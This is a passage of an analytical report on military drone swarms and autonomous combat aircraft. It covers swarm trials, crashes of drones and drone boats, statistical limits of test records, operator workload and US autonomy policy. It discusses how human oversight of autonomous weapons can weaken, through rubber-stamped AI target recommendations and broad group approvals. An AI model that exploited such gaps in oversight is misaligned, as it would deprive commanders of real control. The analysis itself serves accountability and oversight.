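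Swarmer had tested its software with as many as 25 drones by then, three times the largest number the officer reported using in combat. Defense Daily's *Drone Autonomy Company Swarmer Files To Go Public* reported that the company has since filed to list its shares on the Nasdaq. Listing gives Swarmer an incentive to promote its combat record, but it also makes exaggeration riskier because American investors can sue over false statements in a share offering.

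Other large numbers from Ukraine don't show how many drones flew in swarms. Auterion says it has shipped more than 30,000 guidance kits to the country, but a drone with a kit can fly alone. The British Army introduced its own swarm trial by recalling Ukraine's 2025 attack on air bases deep inside Russia, which destroyed dozens of warplanes. That attack is strong evidence of what many cheap drones can do, but the drones did not necessarily operate as a swarm.

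Russia has concentrated some of its best drone operators in a unit called Rubicon. Marks, citing open sources, said the unit buys its own equipment centrally, develops new tactics, trains operators, and hunts artillery and supply hubs behind the Ukrainian front. He credited its success to organisation as much as technology, and did not claim that its drones coordinate with each other. The swarm trial that Russia's research foundation announced had only three drones and ended in a mock strike. Rubicon is a good reason not to judge drone power by swarm software alone, because a well-run unit can do heavy damage with ordinary drones.

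American forces first used the LUCAS, a cheap one-way attack drone copied from an Iranian design, in combat against Iran in 2026. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon selects Shield AI to plug swarm software into LUCAS drone* (2026) reported in May that the Pentagon had chosen Shield AI to add swarm software only after that first use. The strikes on Iran are therefore evidence about the drone itself, not about Shield AI's planned swarm. The company said its software would let the drones "sense, decide, and act independently, without human intervention", with one person commanding the group. Whether "decide" includes choosing the target matters a great deal, because the drone destroys itself on whatever it attacks. Shield AI promised a demonstration for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published a result.

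TechRadar judged in February 2026 that swarming was not yet a dependable battlefield capability. That still seems right for large groups, but the Ukrainian missions suggest that at least one unit was already using swarms of three drones routinely.

### Announced and tested sizes

| Trial or use | Drones in the group | Who chose the targets | Jamming | Weapons | Account from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
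| Camp Blanding, January 2026 | 4, of which 3 struck | Operator | None reported | Live | DefenseScoop, Inside Unmanned Systems |
| US Army exercise, Hawaii | 20 | Not reported | None reported | Unclear | Inside Unmanned Systems |
| Crucible 2, June 2026 | At least 4 required | Not published | Resistance to it wanted | Not published | DefenseScoop, Jamison |
| CARI defensive swarm, 2026 | Not published | Radar and software; operator enabled interception | Two drones briefly lost contact | No hits reported | Lockheed Martin |
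| British Army test bed, 2026 | 8 | Not published | None reported | None reported | Dstl |
| AUKUS, Salisbury Plain, 2026 | Up to 6 | Software searched areas that operators were given | None reported | None reported | Australian Department of Defence |
| Chinese university test, shown January 2026 | More than 200 claimed | Not published | Interference, in a test of unknown size | None reported | Rediff |
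| CETC's Atlas, shown March 2026 | 96 claimed | Not published | "Zero signal" claimed | Not published | Hosford |
| One Ukrainian unit, to September 2025 | Usually 3, at most 8 | People | Common at the front | Live | Wall Street Journal |

The swarms that have been announced are far larger than those with a record of use in difficult conditions. Ukrainian soldiers have used up to eight drones together in combat, and allied soldiers have used six to eight in field trials. The claimed Chinese swarms of 96 and 200 drones are 12 and 25 times as large as a group of eight. Auterion's 20 drones in Hawaii fall in between. They flew in an exercise with troops, but apparently without enemy jamming.

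Military units may have reasons to use small groups of drones even if large ones work. Two bombs may be enough for a trench, and a unit that loses drones every day has good reason not to send 50 at once. Large groups would be more useful against a target with strong air defences, such as a warship, where the attacker needs more drones than the defender can shoot down. Neither Ukraine's three-drone missions nor a status screen on Chinese television can show whether the software would keep working in such an attack.

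The published trials also tend to include only one difficulty at a time. The Camp Blanding trial used live warheads against stationary targets, with no reported jamming. The drones on Salisbury Plain had a difficult search but carried no weapons. The CARI trial involved moving opponents, but no hits were reported. Testers would learn more by flying the same mission with five, 10, 20 and 40 drones, with and without jamming, and counting the targets found, missed and wrongly attacked each time. If the results got worse between 10 and 20 drones, an army would know not to buy software meant to control 200.

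## Crashes, failures and how much reliability the tests can show

Failures can reveal more than successes about how a system works, because crashes are investigated and successful trials are rarely explained. The public record for 2025 and 2026 includes one destroyed combat jet, two groups of drone boats that failed at sea, and several smaller drones that crashed. None of the published causes involves a learned agent choosing a bad tactic, but the record of failure-free operation is far too short to show that the systems are reliable.

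### The loss of a YFQ-42A

On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after taking off from a California desert airport owned by its maker, General Atomics. Nobody was hurt, and the company paused test flights that day, according to its *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026). The company and the Air Force jointly reviewed the crash. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) called the aircraft a total loss and blamed an "autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". Engineers changed the software, and technical authorities approved the change. Flights resumed on 20 May, a company spokesman told Defense One (2026).

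An autopilot needs the jet's weight and centre of gravity to work out how far to move the control surfaces. In a stable aircraft, the centre of gravity, the point where the aircraft would balance, lies a little ahead of the point through which changes in lift act. The distance between the two points makes the nose tend to return to where it was after a disturbance. If the autopilot assumes a distance of 30 centimetres but the real distance is 15, the jet resists pitching half as strongly as assumed, and the same movement of the control surfaces tilts the nose about twice as far. Lift grows with the square of speed, so a jet that is 10% heavier than its autopilot assumes needs about 5% more speed to stay up. Just after take-off, a jet is slow and low, so it has little room to recover from either error.

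The company's announcement did not give the size or cause of the error. Its description fits either a faulty formula or a wrong figure entered by hand, though the software change makes a faulty formula more likely.

The YFQ-42A crashed because of a failure in its flight control software, the lowest layer. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* noted that the autopilot is separate from the mission autonomy software that Shield AI and Collins are developing. The autopilot would have made the same miscalculation whether a person or an AI agent had ordered the climb, so the crash is not evidence that AI agents fly badly.

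It still matters for autonomy because all of an agent's decisions pass through this layer. An agent that learned to fly a correctly balanced jet in simulation would send sensible commands to a real jet that responded wrongly. A safety monitor such as Guardrails might not help if its model of the aircraft contained the same wrong weight.

The conventional layer was new in this case, so it could not be treated as a solved problem. The company's president, David Alexander, said the fault lay in a newly designed, high-performance autopilot developed for the CCA prototype, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. The X-62A tests new agents on top of safety software that engineers proved in the 1990s. A programme that changes both layers at once has more possible sources of faults.

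Weight and balance also change during a fight, as the jet burns fuel and launches missiles. An AIM-120 weighs roughly 150 kilograms. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reported that the YFQ-42A has since launched one at a digital target. That launch is some evidence that the corrected software can cope with the change.

Encouragingly, engineers quickly traced the crash to a particular miscalculation and had the model flying again in just over six weeks. Faulty behavior in a learned agent, like the drone interceptor's rudder swings, may be harder to trace.

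### Drone boats that stopped and collided

The US Navy's trouble with drone boats in 2025 is better evidence about coordination. One company's software was directing boats that other companies had built, and the Air Force is setting up its CCAs the same way.

In May 2025 the Navy tried to launch 30 boats that relied on Lattice, Anduril's software for directing groups of uncrewed vehicles. According to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, the boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, and crews towed them to shore overnight, finishing at nine in the morning. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, summarising the same report, gives the number of idled boats as over a dozen.

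It is reasonable to design a boat to stop its engine when it receives commands it cannot accept, which is better than continuing at speed under orders nobody understands. But a boat without power drifts, and in the exercise these boats became a potential hazard to other vessels. A jet has no equivalent fallback because it can't stop in flight.

The number of boats that failed together is more worrying than the failures themselves, because a swarm can't make up for its lost members when the same fault stops many of them at once. If each of the 30 boats had an independent 10% chance of stopping that night, the chance that 13 or more would stop would be about one in 400,000, so a shared cause is far more likely.

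Four sailors wrote in a follow-up report that the company's representatives had misguided the military. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was corrected immediately. The Navy said the exercise was handled safely. Both accounts can be true, because a dangerous exercise can end without injuries. According to Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, Anduril replied that several boats had needed a tow because of a software fault, which it fixed before testing resumed. It also argued, reasonably, that large exercises bring together systems built on different assumptions and are the right place for such problems to appear. Chomsky's account of the reply includes no answer to the sailors' complaint about the company's advice.

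Two more accidents followed that summer, during separate Navy tests. In one, a support boat was towing an autonomous vessel from BlackSea, a maker of small naval drones, when the vessel suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat. Rescuers pulled the captain from the water. In the other, off California in July, a drone boat stalled. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, a second boat hit its starboard side, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water. One boat came from BlackSea and the other from its rival Saronic. Reuters published videos of the collision in August 2025.

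A single anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from software failures combined with human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. No official investigation has confirmed this. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment. The Pentagon said it runs drone tests with a "competitive and iterative approach". It also indefinitely paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, which supplied some of the autonomy software. L3Harris said it stood behind the product's safety.

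Failures of this kind can happen even if each program does what its engineers intended. For example, the external software might store an order to travel at 15 knots before the link drops. A crew then takes the silent boat under tow. When the link returns, the boat's own system receives the valid order and opens the throttle. Reuters did not report that this happened, but such a sequence could capsize a boat even if the crew acted reasonably. A collision can also happen if the moving boat relies on position messages that the stalled boat has stopped sending.

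That April, the Navy unit that bought the boats had called a demonstration of software for BlackSea's vessels "a major step forward". That may have been accurate, but a demonstration usually follows a rehearsed sequence, which is unlikely to include towing or a stalled boat nearby.

Both companies' boats have done better since. In July 2026, three of Saronic's Corsairs struck a maintenance facility at the Bandar Abbas naval base in Iran, and a BlackSea boat took part in a live-fire sinking exercise off Hawaii, according to Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026). The failures of 2025 therefore don't show that such boats can't work. But the strike used only a tenth as many boats as the Navy tried to launch in May 2025, and the account of it doesn't make clear whether or how they coordinated.

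### Anduril's other failures

The record of Anduril, which also makes the YFQ-44A, shows how hard it is to calculate a failure rate from a list of failures. In January 2025 a Ghost X, a small helicopter drone, spun out of control and crashed near soldiers during an exercise in Germany. In August the engine of an Anduril uncrewed jet was damaged before a planned flight, and an interceptor drone crashed in Oregon and started a 22-acre fire. In November an Air Force plane over Florida released an Anduril Altius drone, which dived 8,000 feet into the ground. A second Altius spiralled to earth in a separate test soon afterwards. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* reports both Altius crashes, citing an Air Force test summary.

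An Anduril spokeswoman told Reuters that the incidents it had documented were "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests, and that the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours. In its blog post, the company said it runs thousands of tests a year across all its products. These figures can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because Reuters could not find out how many Altius flights had failed in total and Anduril gave no total for failures.

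Anduril has confirmed several of the failures itself, so it matters little to the evidence who passed the stories on. Its chief executive, Brian Schimpf, suggested to Semafor that established contractors were behind the bad press, and he may be right about the source.

### Which layer failed

| Failure | Layer | Published cause | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost X crash, January 2025 | Mechanical | Rotor problem | Anduril says it fixed the problem |
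| Drone boats idle, May 2025 | Probably the interface between suppliers' software | Software fault; boats rejected inputs | Anduril says it fixed the fault |
| Support boat capsizes, summer 2025 | Interface and human error | One anonymous source | Not published |
| Drone boats collide, July 2025 | Interface and human error | One anonymous source | Pentagon paused the L3Harris contract |
| Anduril jet's engine, August 2025 | Mechanical | A nail, found after a ground run | YFQ-44A first flew in October |
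| Interceptor fire in Oregon, August 2025 | Unknown | Not published | Not published |
| Two Altius crashes, November 2025 | Unknown | Not published | Not published |
| YFQ-42A crash, April 2026 | Flight control software | Wrong weight and centre of gravity | Software change; flights resumed in May |

(The detail about the nail comes from The Daily Wire's *Crashed Drones From Defense Startup Highlight American Ingenuity, Not Failure*, which defended the company.)

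"Human error" is the least informative label in the table because it doesn't separate an operator's mistake from a design flaw. If an operator sends a command at the wrong moment while the boat is under tow, and the boat obeys it, both the operator and the boat's designer made a mistake. Retraining the operator would not correct the design.

The table contains no failure of an AI agent's judgement. The agents may be good, or they may have had few chances to fail, since most have flown with a safety pilot aboard or on tasks that people chose. I think the most important reason may be that errors of judgement are harder to see than crashes. A jet that follows the wrong aircraft during a test still lands safely, and reporters never receive a video of it.

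### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians usually set this chance at 5% and solve for p. For small p the answer is very close to

p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded up. This calculation, known as the rule of three, gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

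| Clean record | Successes | Rule of three | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm Aero's live-fire hits | 3 | 100% | 63.2% |
| Guardrails test points | 14 | 21.4% | 19.3% |
| X-62A intercepts with a live sensor | 27 | 11.1% | 10.5% |
| A hypothetical 300 flights | 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Even if every attempt succeeded, the 27 intercepts are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to about 10%. If there were 30 attempts and three failed, the upper bound would be about 24%.

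The acceptable failure rate depends on what counts as a failure. If failure means losing an aircraft, and 1,000 CCAs each flew 200 times a year, a loss rate of 1% per flight would cause the Air Force to lose 2,000 a year, twice the whole fleet. At one loss in 10,000 flights it would lose 20 a year, which it might accept for a cheap aircraft with nobody aboard. At one in 100,000 it would lose two.

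Showing a loss rate below one in 100,000 flights would take 300,000 flights without a loss. The Air Force wants about 150 jets by the end of the decade, and at one flight each per day, they would need about five and a half years to fly that many. A single loss would raise the requirement to about 474,000 flights.

### Why the true uncertainty is larger

The rule of three assumes that each trial is a fresh draw from the same set of conditions. The X-62A made its 27 intercepts on only eight flights, all in one month and against the same type of aircraft. Intercepts on the same flight share the weather, the sensor's condition and the crew. Survey statisticians use a simple approximation for grouped data like this:

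effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the average number of trials in each group, about 3.4 per flight, and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical.

| Similarity within a flight (ρ) | Effective trials | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | about 10% |
| 0.5 | 12 | about 22% |
| 1 | 8 | about 31% |

Even this correction covers only the conditions that someone flew in. A weight error that appears only with a certain load would cause trouble whenever the jet carried that load, but a thousand flights without that load would give no warning. An enemy makes this worse by looking for the conditions in which the system fails and creating them as often as possible, so a rate measured on a friendly range may not apply at all.

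Software updates weaken the count further. If a CCA unit flies ten sorties a day and installs new software every night, no version has more than ten flights, which leaves an upper bound of about 26%. Discarding all earlier flights would be too strict, because most updates leave most behaviour unchanged and many remove known faults. But someone has to show that an update did not affect the behaviour in question. Guertin, Schmidt and Robert (2026) warned in *The Pentagon’s Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* that a single update can cause cascading failures and that the military can field software faster than anyone can assess it objectively.

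If the mission autonomy and the autopilot are separate layers, earlier flights still count as evidence about the autopilot when only the mission autonomy changes. But a change to either program can break the communication between them. The suspected faults in the drone boats were in how one program communicated with another.

### Filling the gap with simulation and gradual use

No air force will fly 300,000 tests before it uses a new jet, so the remaining evidence has to come from something other than flight tests. The Pentagon's independent office for operational testing (DOT&E) called live testing across all combat scenarios "simply not feasible" in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). It wants simulation to cover more of those scenarios, provided testers continuously check the simulations against physical results.

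A good way to check a simulator is to use it to predict the results of, say, 20 flights before anyone flies them, including some near the limits of what the jet can do. If the predictions hold, engineers can trust the simulator somewhat for conditions between those they tested, but much less for conditions outside that range. A simulator can run 300,000 flights overnight, but if engineers copied the autopilot's faulty weight formula into it, all of those flights could end well without revealing the fault.

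Simulation is more useful for deciding which flights to make. A team could search millions of simulated flights for the combinations of load, speed and wind in which the jet comes closest to losing control, then test those in real flights. Twenty flights chosen this way can be more informative than hundreds of routine ones. DOT&E also favours using statistical methods to choose test conditions, so that a few tests yield as much information as possible.

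Staged fielding means letting a system do low-risk work first and widening its permissions as its record grows. A CCA might fly alone over a range for its first 300 flights, join crewed jets once it has a clean record there, and carry live missiles after 3,000 flights. DOT&E plans to use data from early versions that units already operate, as well as from contractors' tests. Staged fielding is weakest at the step from peacetime to war, because thousands of calm flights provide little evidence of how a system will handle jamming. A commander losing a war will also have strong reasons to skip a stage.

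### What the auditors and official testers found

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment*, published in July 2026, found that 18 of 40 programmes that entered the Pentagon's rapid acquisition pathway between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technologies. GAO examined eight programmes that are still on the pathway, and seven of them have technologies that need more work. It recommended that rapid programmes start only with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately, and the Pentagon agreed.

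This finding is about rapid programmes in general, and the CCA is not among the 12 Air Force programmes that GAO assessed individually. The pattern is still a reason for caution about the CCA, because the Air Force chose its airframes before its mission autonomy software. However, the Air Force is developing that software under separate contracts, which is close to what GAO recommends for immature technology.

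Traditionally, a contractor tests its product, then the military's developers test it, and finally independent testers try it under realistic conditions. According to its report, DOT&E now wants to greatly reduce or even eliminate the barriers between these stages of Pentagon testing to field weapons sooner. Independent testers who arrive early can catch a flaw while it is cheap to fix, but they also risk relying on data that the manufacturer collected under conditions it chose.

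The Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, has fewer people to guard against this. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, about half its earlier staff, and ended its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant work. But DOT&E says in its report that testing complex systems takes deep expertise across many technical fields, and it lists AI and autonomy among the new capabilities testers must keep up with. Halving the staff makes that harder, even if some of the work was redundant.

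### The case for testing faster

Colonel Helfrich said the response to the YFQ-42A crash in April supported the Air Force's approach of accepting risk in testing "instead of operational risk", according to Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*. A fault found in a prototype can be fixed before production jets are used in a war. The crash did not stop the programme, because the other CCA model kept flying during the pause.

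The rule of three can also estimate how many flights it takes to find a fault, which supports part of this argument. A team needs about 60 flights to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 20 flights. A team that flies 60 times a month will probably find it within a month, while one that flies five times a month will need a year. Fast testing is very good at finding common faults, which make up most of the faults in a new aircraft.

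Some faults also appear only in combat. Anduril sent about 40 early Ghost drones to Ukraine, where Russian jamming defeated many of their flight plans. The company redesigned the drone after feedback from the front. Successful flights over an American range without jammers would not have revealed the problem. Anduril argues on similar grounds that an "85 percent solution" today is better than a perfect one that comes too late, which is often true for a country already at war.

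Defenders of fast testing also point to history. The Daily Wire recalled that the CORONA spy satellites failed 12 times before one returned film, and that early Thor missiles blew up at or near the launch pad. These examples show that a programme can recover from many failures, but not that failures predict success, because people remember CORONA for eventually working. The Pentagon's Replicator programme also had persistent faults, and it was dissolved.

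The argument for testing quickly is much stronger than the argument for buying quickly. General Atomics announced its production contract on 17 June (McDonald, *USAF awards GA-ASI production contract for FQ-42A Dark Merlin*), four weeks after the YFQ-42A returned to the air with its corrected autopilot. Even if the company's test fleet had made three flights a day in those four weeks without a problem, the 84 flights would not have ruled out a failure rate of about 3.5%.

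## Whether one person can supervise many armed aircraft

The tests can't yet show that autonomous aircraft rarely attack the wrong target, so armed forces rely on people to catch the software's mistakes. Armed forces also want each person to command more aircraft, but that makes mistakes harder to catch if the aircraft need decisions faster than one person can make them.

### What the OFFSET exercises measured

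Early research with ground robots suggested that one person could not handle very many. Julie Adams of Oregon State University told IEEE Spectrum that as the number of robots grew, the operator's workload rose and overall performance often fell.

DARPA's OFFSET programme let researchers study much larger groups outdoors, in field experiments held about every six months (*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, 2023). In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied the workload of the person in charge during exercises at US Army urban training sites. Their team's software was meant to let one operator run up to 250 vehicles. The fleet for the final exercise had 44 ground robots and 139 drones, 183 vehicles in total, according to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023). One "swarm commander" directed it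 through a virtual-reality display.

Oregon State's researchers estimate workload from wearable sensors, which avoids interrupting people to ask how busy they are. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024), a later study of delivery-drone pilots, explains how an algorithm combines mental, visual, physical and other demands into a score from 0 to 100. A score of 60 or more counts as overload, and one below 20 as underload, when a person may stop paying attention.

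The swarm commanders crossed the overload threshold "frequently, but just for a few minutes at a time", Adams said in Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*. They still completed their missions, often in difficult wind and temperatures. This is good evidence that one person can direct more than 100 robots in the field.

This evidence is weaker for armed aircraft. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 3.6 kilometres in three minutes, so a short overload could last for an entire attack. Overload is also most likely when many things happen at once, which may be when someone has to decide whether to fire. And a workload score doesn't measure judgement, because a relaxed operator can still approve the wrong target.

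On a second OFFSET team, one operator commanded more than 150 vehicles with support from a commander, an engineer who monitored the swarm's condition, and field staff. If there were six field staff, for example, the team would have had nine people, or about 17 vehicles per person.

### When the swarm changes size

A swarm in combat will lose drones and receive new ones. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested how these changes affect the person watching. They recruited 34 people online and showed them seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished during each clip, and the viewers had to name its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7.

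Viewers generally rated the workload as the same or lower when the swarm grew by two or four drones, compared with when its size had not changed. They tended to rate the workload as the same or higher when the swarm shrank by two, as if they still felt the effort of tracking the larger swarm. A commander who has just lost two drones may therefore be under more strain than expected for the number of drones left.

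When the number of drones changed by eight between clips, this pattern disappeared, but the change affected accuracy. For example, viewers were less accurate with 16 drones when the previous clip had shown eight than when it had also shown 16. The evidence for any particular change is limited because the 18 participants in the experiment with large changes saw each one only 54 times in total. An accuracy near 50% would therefore have a margin of error of at least 13 percentage points.

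The viewers also had no orders to give. Hunt and colleagues pointed out that software can do most of the monitoring, leaving operators to assign tasks and deal with new problems. The study is still a good reason to vary the number of drones during a trial when testing supervisors.

### Approving without checking

An operator who trusts the software too much can be a poor safeguard even with plenty of time. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) described the risk that operators will approve a computer's recommendations automatically, without real control.

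Suppose software proposes 96 targets and five are wrong. A careful reviewer might reject four of the five, but one who has stopped looking closely after seeing hundreds of correct recommendations might approve all 96. The records would then show human approval for every strike, although nobody had properly checked the targets.

More accurate software can make it harder for a human reviewer to stay alert. If one recommendation in 20 is wrong and each takes ten seconds to review, the reviewer sees an error about every three minutes. If one in 1,000 is wrong, almost three hours pass between errors. The more accurate software may still cause fewer wrong strikes, but the human check adds less protection than it seems to.

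Testers could measure over-trust by planting wrong recommendations in a trial and counting how many the operator catches. By the rule of three, an operator who catches all 30 of 30 could still have a miss rate of up to about 10%. Testers do not appear to have published such a count for any of the swarm trials. The operator also needs independent information, such as a second camera view, because a screen that shows only the software's label leaves little to check the label against.

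### What one approval settles

If one person separately approved an attack by each of the 96 drones in CETC's claimed swarm and spent ten seconds on each, the approvals would take

96 × 10 seconds = 960 seconds = 16 minutes

If the drones waited to strike together, the first approval would be almost 16 minutes old when they struck. A truck travelling at 30 km/h could have moved 8 kilometres in that time. If every drone had to attack within a minute of finding its target, one person could approve only six drones, and the unit would need 16 people for all 96.

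A single approval for the whole group takes seconds, but it settles far less. How much it settles depends on what the person approves.

| What the person approves | Example | What the software still decides | Closest published case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A target | "Destroy this launcher" | How to reach it | Camp Blanding strike; Ukrainian missions; MQ-28 missile shot |
| An area | "Attack launchers inside this square" | Which objects are launchers | Swedish strike with a map that a person drew |
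| A time window | "You may attack until 14:20" | When to attack, and whatever else the order leaves open | None |
| A type of behaviour | "Intercept drones that get past you" | Which aircraft to intercept, and when | CARI, after the operator enabled interception |

The organisers of the CCA missile shots, Crucible 2 and the Chinese swarm tests did not publish exactly what their operators approved.

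A time limit matters even when the area stays the same. Software that mistakes one civilian vehicle in 50 for a target has about a 10% chance of at least one mistake among five vehicles. If two more vehicles arrive each minute, it will have assessed 25 after ten minutes, and the chance rises to about 40%.

Approving a type of behaviour can leave even more undecided. One command that the Pentagon wants drones to follow tells them to hold position and save battery "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo", according to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*. The software has to decide what counts as a threat, and the order doesn't specify what the drones should do once one crosses the line.

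Group approval can still be the better choice. A commander who spends five minutes studying an area, then limits the attack to one type of target for the next ten minutes, may make a better decision than someone who rushes through 96 separate approvals. But a good group order needs several limits, and someone must be able to cancel it if the situation changes.

### Why US policy does not require a human in the loop

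The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this requires human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not manual control of it. A commander who sets the area, time limit and type of target for a swarm could therefore meet the requirement without approving any individual strike.

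In a 2018 paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level of judgement varies with the weapon and the situation. This flexibility is sensible for a policy that covers everything from guided missiles to base defences, but it gives a swarm commander little guidance on how much to delegate.

In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said the policy required a human to authorise an engagement at some point. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* called him "simply wrong". Pelini was discussing the 2012 version, but the 2023 version doesn't require a human in the loop either.

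The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human intervention, even if an operator can still stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The Air Force uses "semi-autonomous" more loosely, to describe how its CCAs fly.

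Autonomous weapons generally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this review if they have no autonomous mode. A swarm designed only to attack particular tanks an operator picks would therefore be exempt. It is less clear whether "all the armour in this valley" would count as a specific target group, because the definition doesn't limit the size of a group.

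Some defensive weapons are also exempt from the review. To qualify, they must have a human supervisor, target equipment rather than people, and protect places such as occupied bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. A defensive swarm like CARI might qualify. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review for urgent military needs, though a recent law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver.

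The rules also require a weapon to complete its attack within the area and time the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator for further input. A swarm that has lost contact with its operator can't ask, so it would have to stop. Officials also have to review an autonomous weapon again if its algorithms or intended targets differ substantially from the approved version. A supplier that hopes to update software overnight might therefore have to wait for a new review, depending on what counts as substantial.

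President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June, ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The January 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version. Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need an update rather than a complete rewrite.

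Military doctrine is already moving towards less human involvement. In its revised guide to choosing targets, approved in April 2026, the Pentagon envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. That would put people on the loop. A Pentagon official responded that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both statements can be true, because the guide describes future systems and the official described current practice. But the official's assurance depends on which decisions the Pentagon considers critical.

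### Doubts in Congress

A commentary in Defense One reported growing anxiety in Congress that the directive cannot cope with thousands of autonomous systems, but it named no lawmakers. It called human-in-the-loop oversight of that many systems a "mathematical impossibility". That is a good reason not to require separate approval for every strike, but the directive doesn't require it. The more serious problem is that the directive allows strikes to be approved as a group without making clear how broad an approval may be.

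The Senate Armed Services Committee has tried to define human judgement more precisely. Liang (2026) reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the committee's draft defence bill would require systems to let operators supervise and stop them, and to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The bill would also set up a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could reveal errors of judgement that don't end in a crash.

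The draft would make a swarm's mistakes easier to investigate, but none of the requirements Liang described limits how many drones one person may supervise. A button that stops all 96 drones could satisfy the rule on stopping them, even if the operator could not realistically notice that one was about to hit the wrong vehicle.

The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it largely supports autonomous weapons but has doubts about how to control them. The House version gives the Pentagon more freedom. Negotiators were still working on a final bill in November 2026, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*.

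Written rules also need people to apply them. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) described a GAO survey of officials working on ten military AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's responsible-AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after fielding. The office that helps teach the principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage, but the staffing problem affects the whole department.

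### The limits AI companies set

Some companies have set their own limits in the Orchestrator challenge. The Decoder, citing Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI's technology will help turn spoken commands into digital instructions but will not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or select targets.

This limit keeps OpenAI's models away from the most dangerous decisions, but translation can still affect who gets attacked. If a commander orders drones to watch for "threats" and the model translates this as "armed vehicles", the model has helped define the target.

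Google withdrew after getting past the first round. BGR reported that Bloomberg had reviewed records indicating that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Google officially blamed a lack of "resourcing", and a spokesperson said it wanted to focus on work where its models were most effective. These explanations could all be true. The records are probably better evidence than a public statement, but the review may not have caused the decision that followed it. Google has agreed to supply the Pentagon with AI for any "lawful governmental purpose", so it evidently has no general objection to military work.

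The limits that companies set on the use of their AI are a weak safeguard because the Pentagon can turn to another supplier. SpaceX and xAI are reportedly working together on the whole Orchestrator project. When Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance, the Pentagon declared it a supply chain risk, and the company sued. Under the June presidential memorandum, agencies must also ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system that American forces depend on. There is a reasonable case for this, since a commander can't rely on software that its maker might switch off during a battle, but it leaves the government responsible for setting the limits.

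### The UN talks

Many governments want international law to set those limits. They have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts mines and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026 an expert group agreed on elements for a possible new instrument but did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

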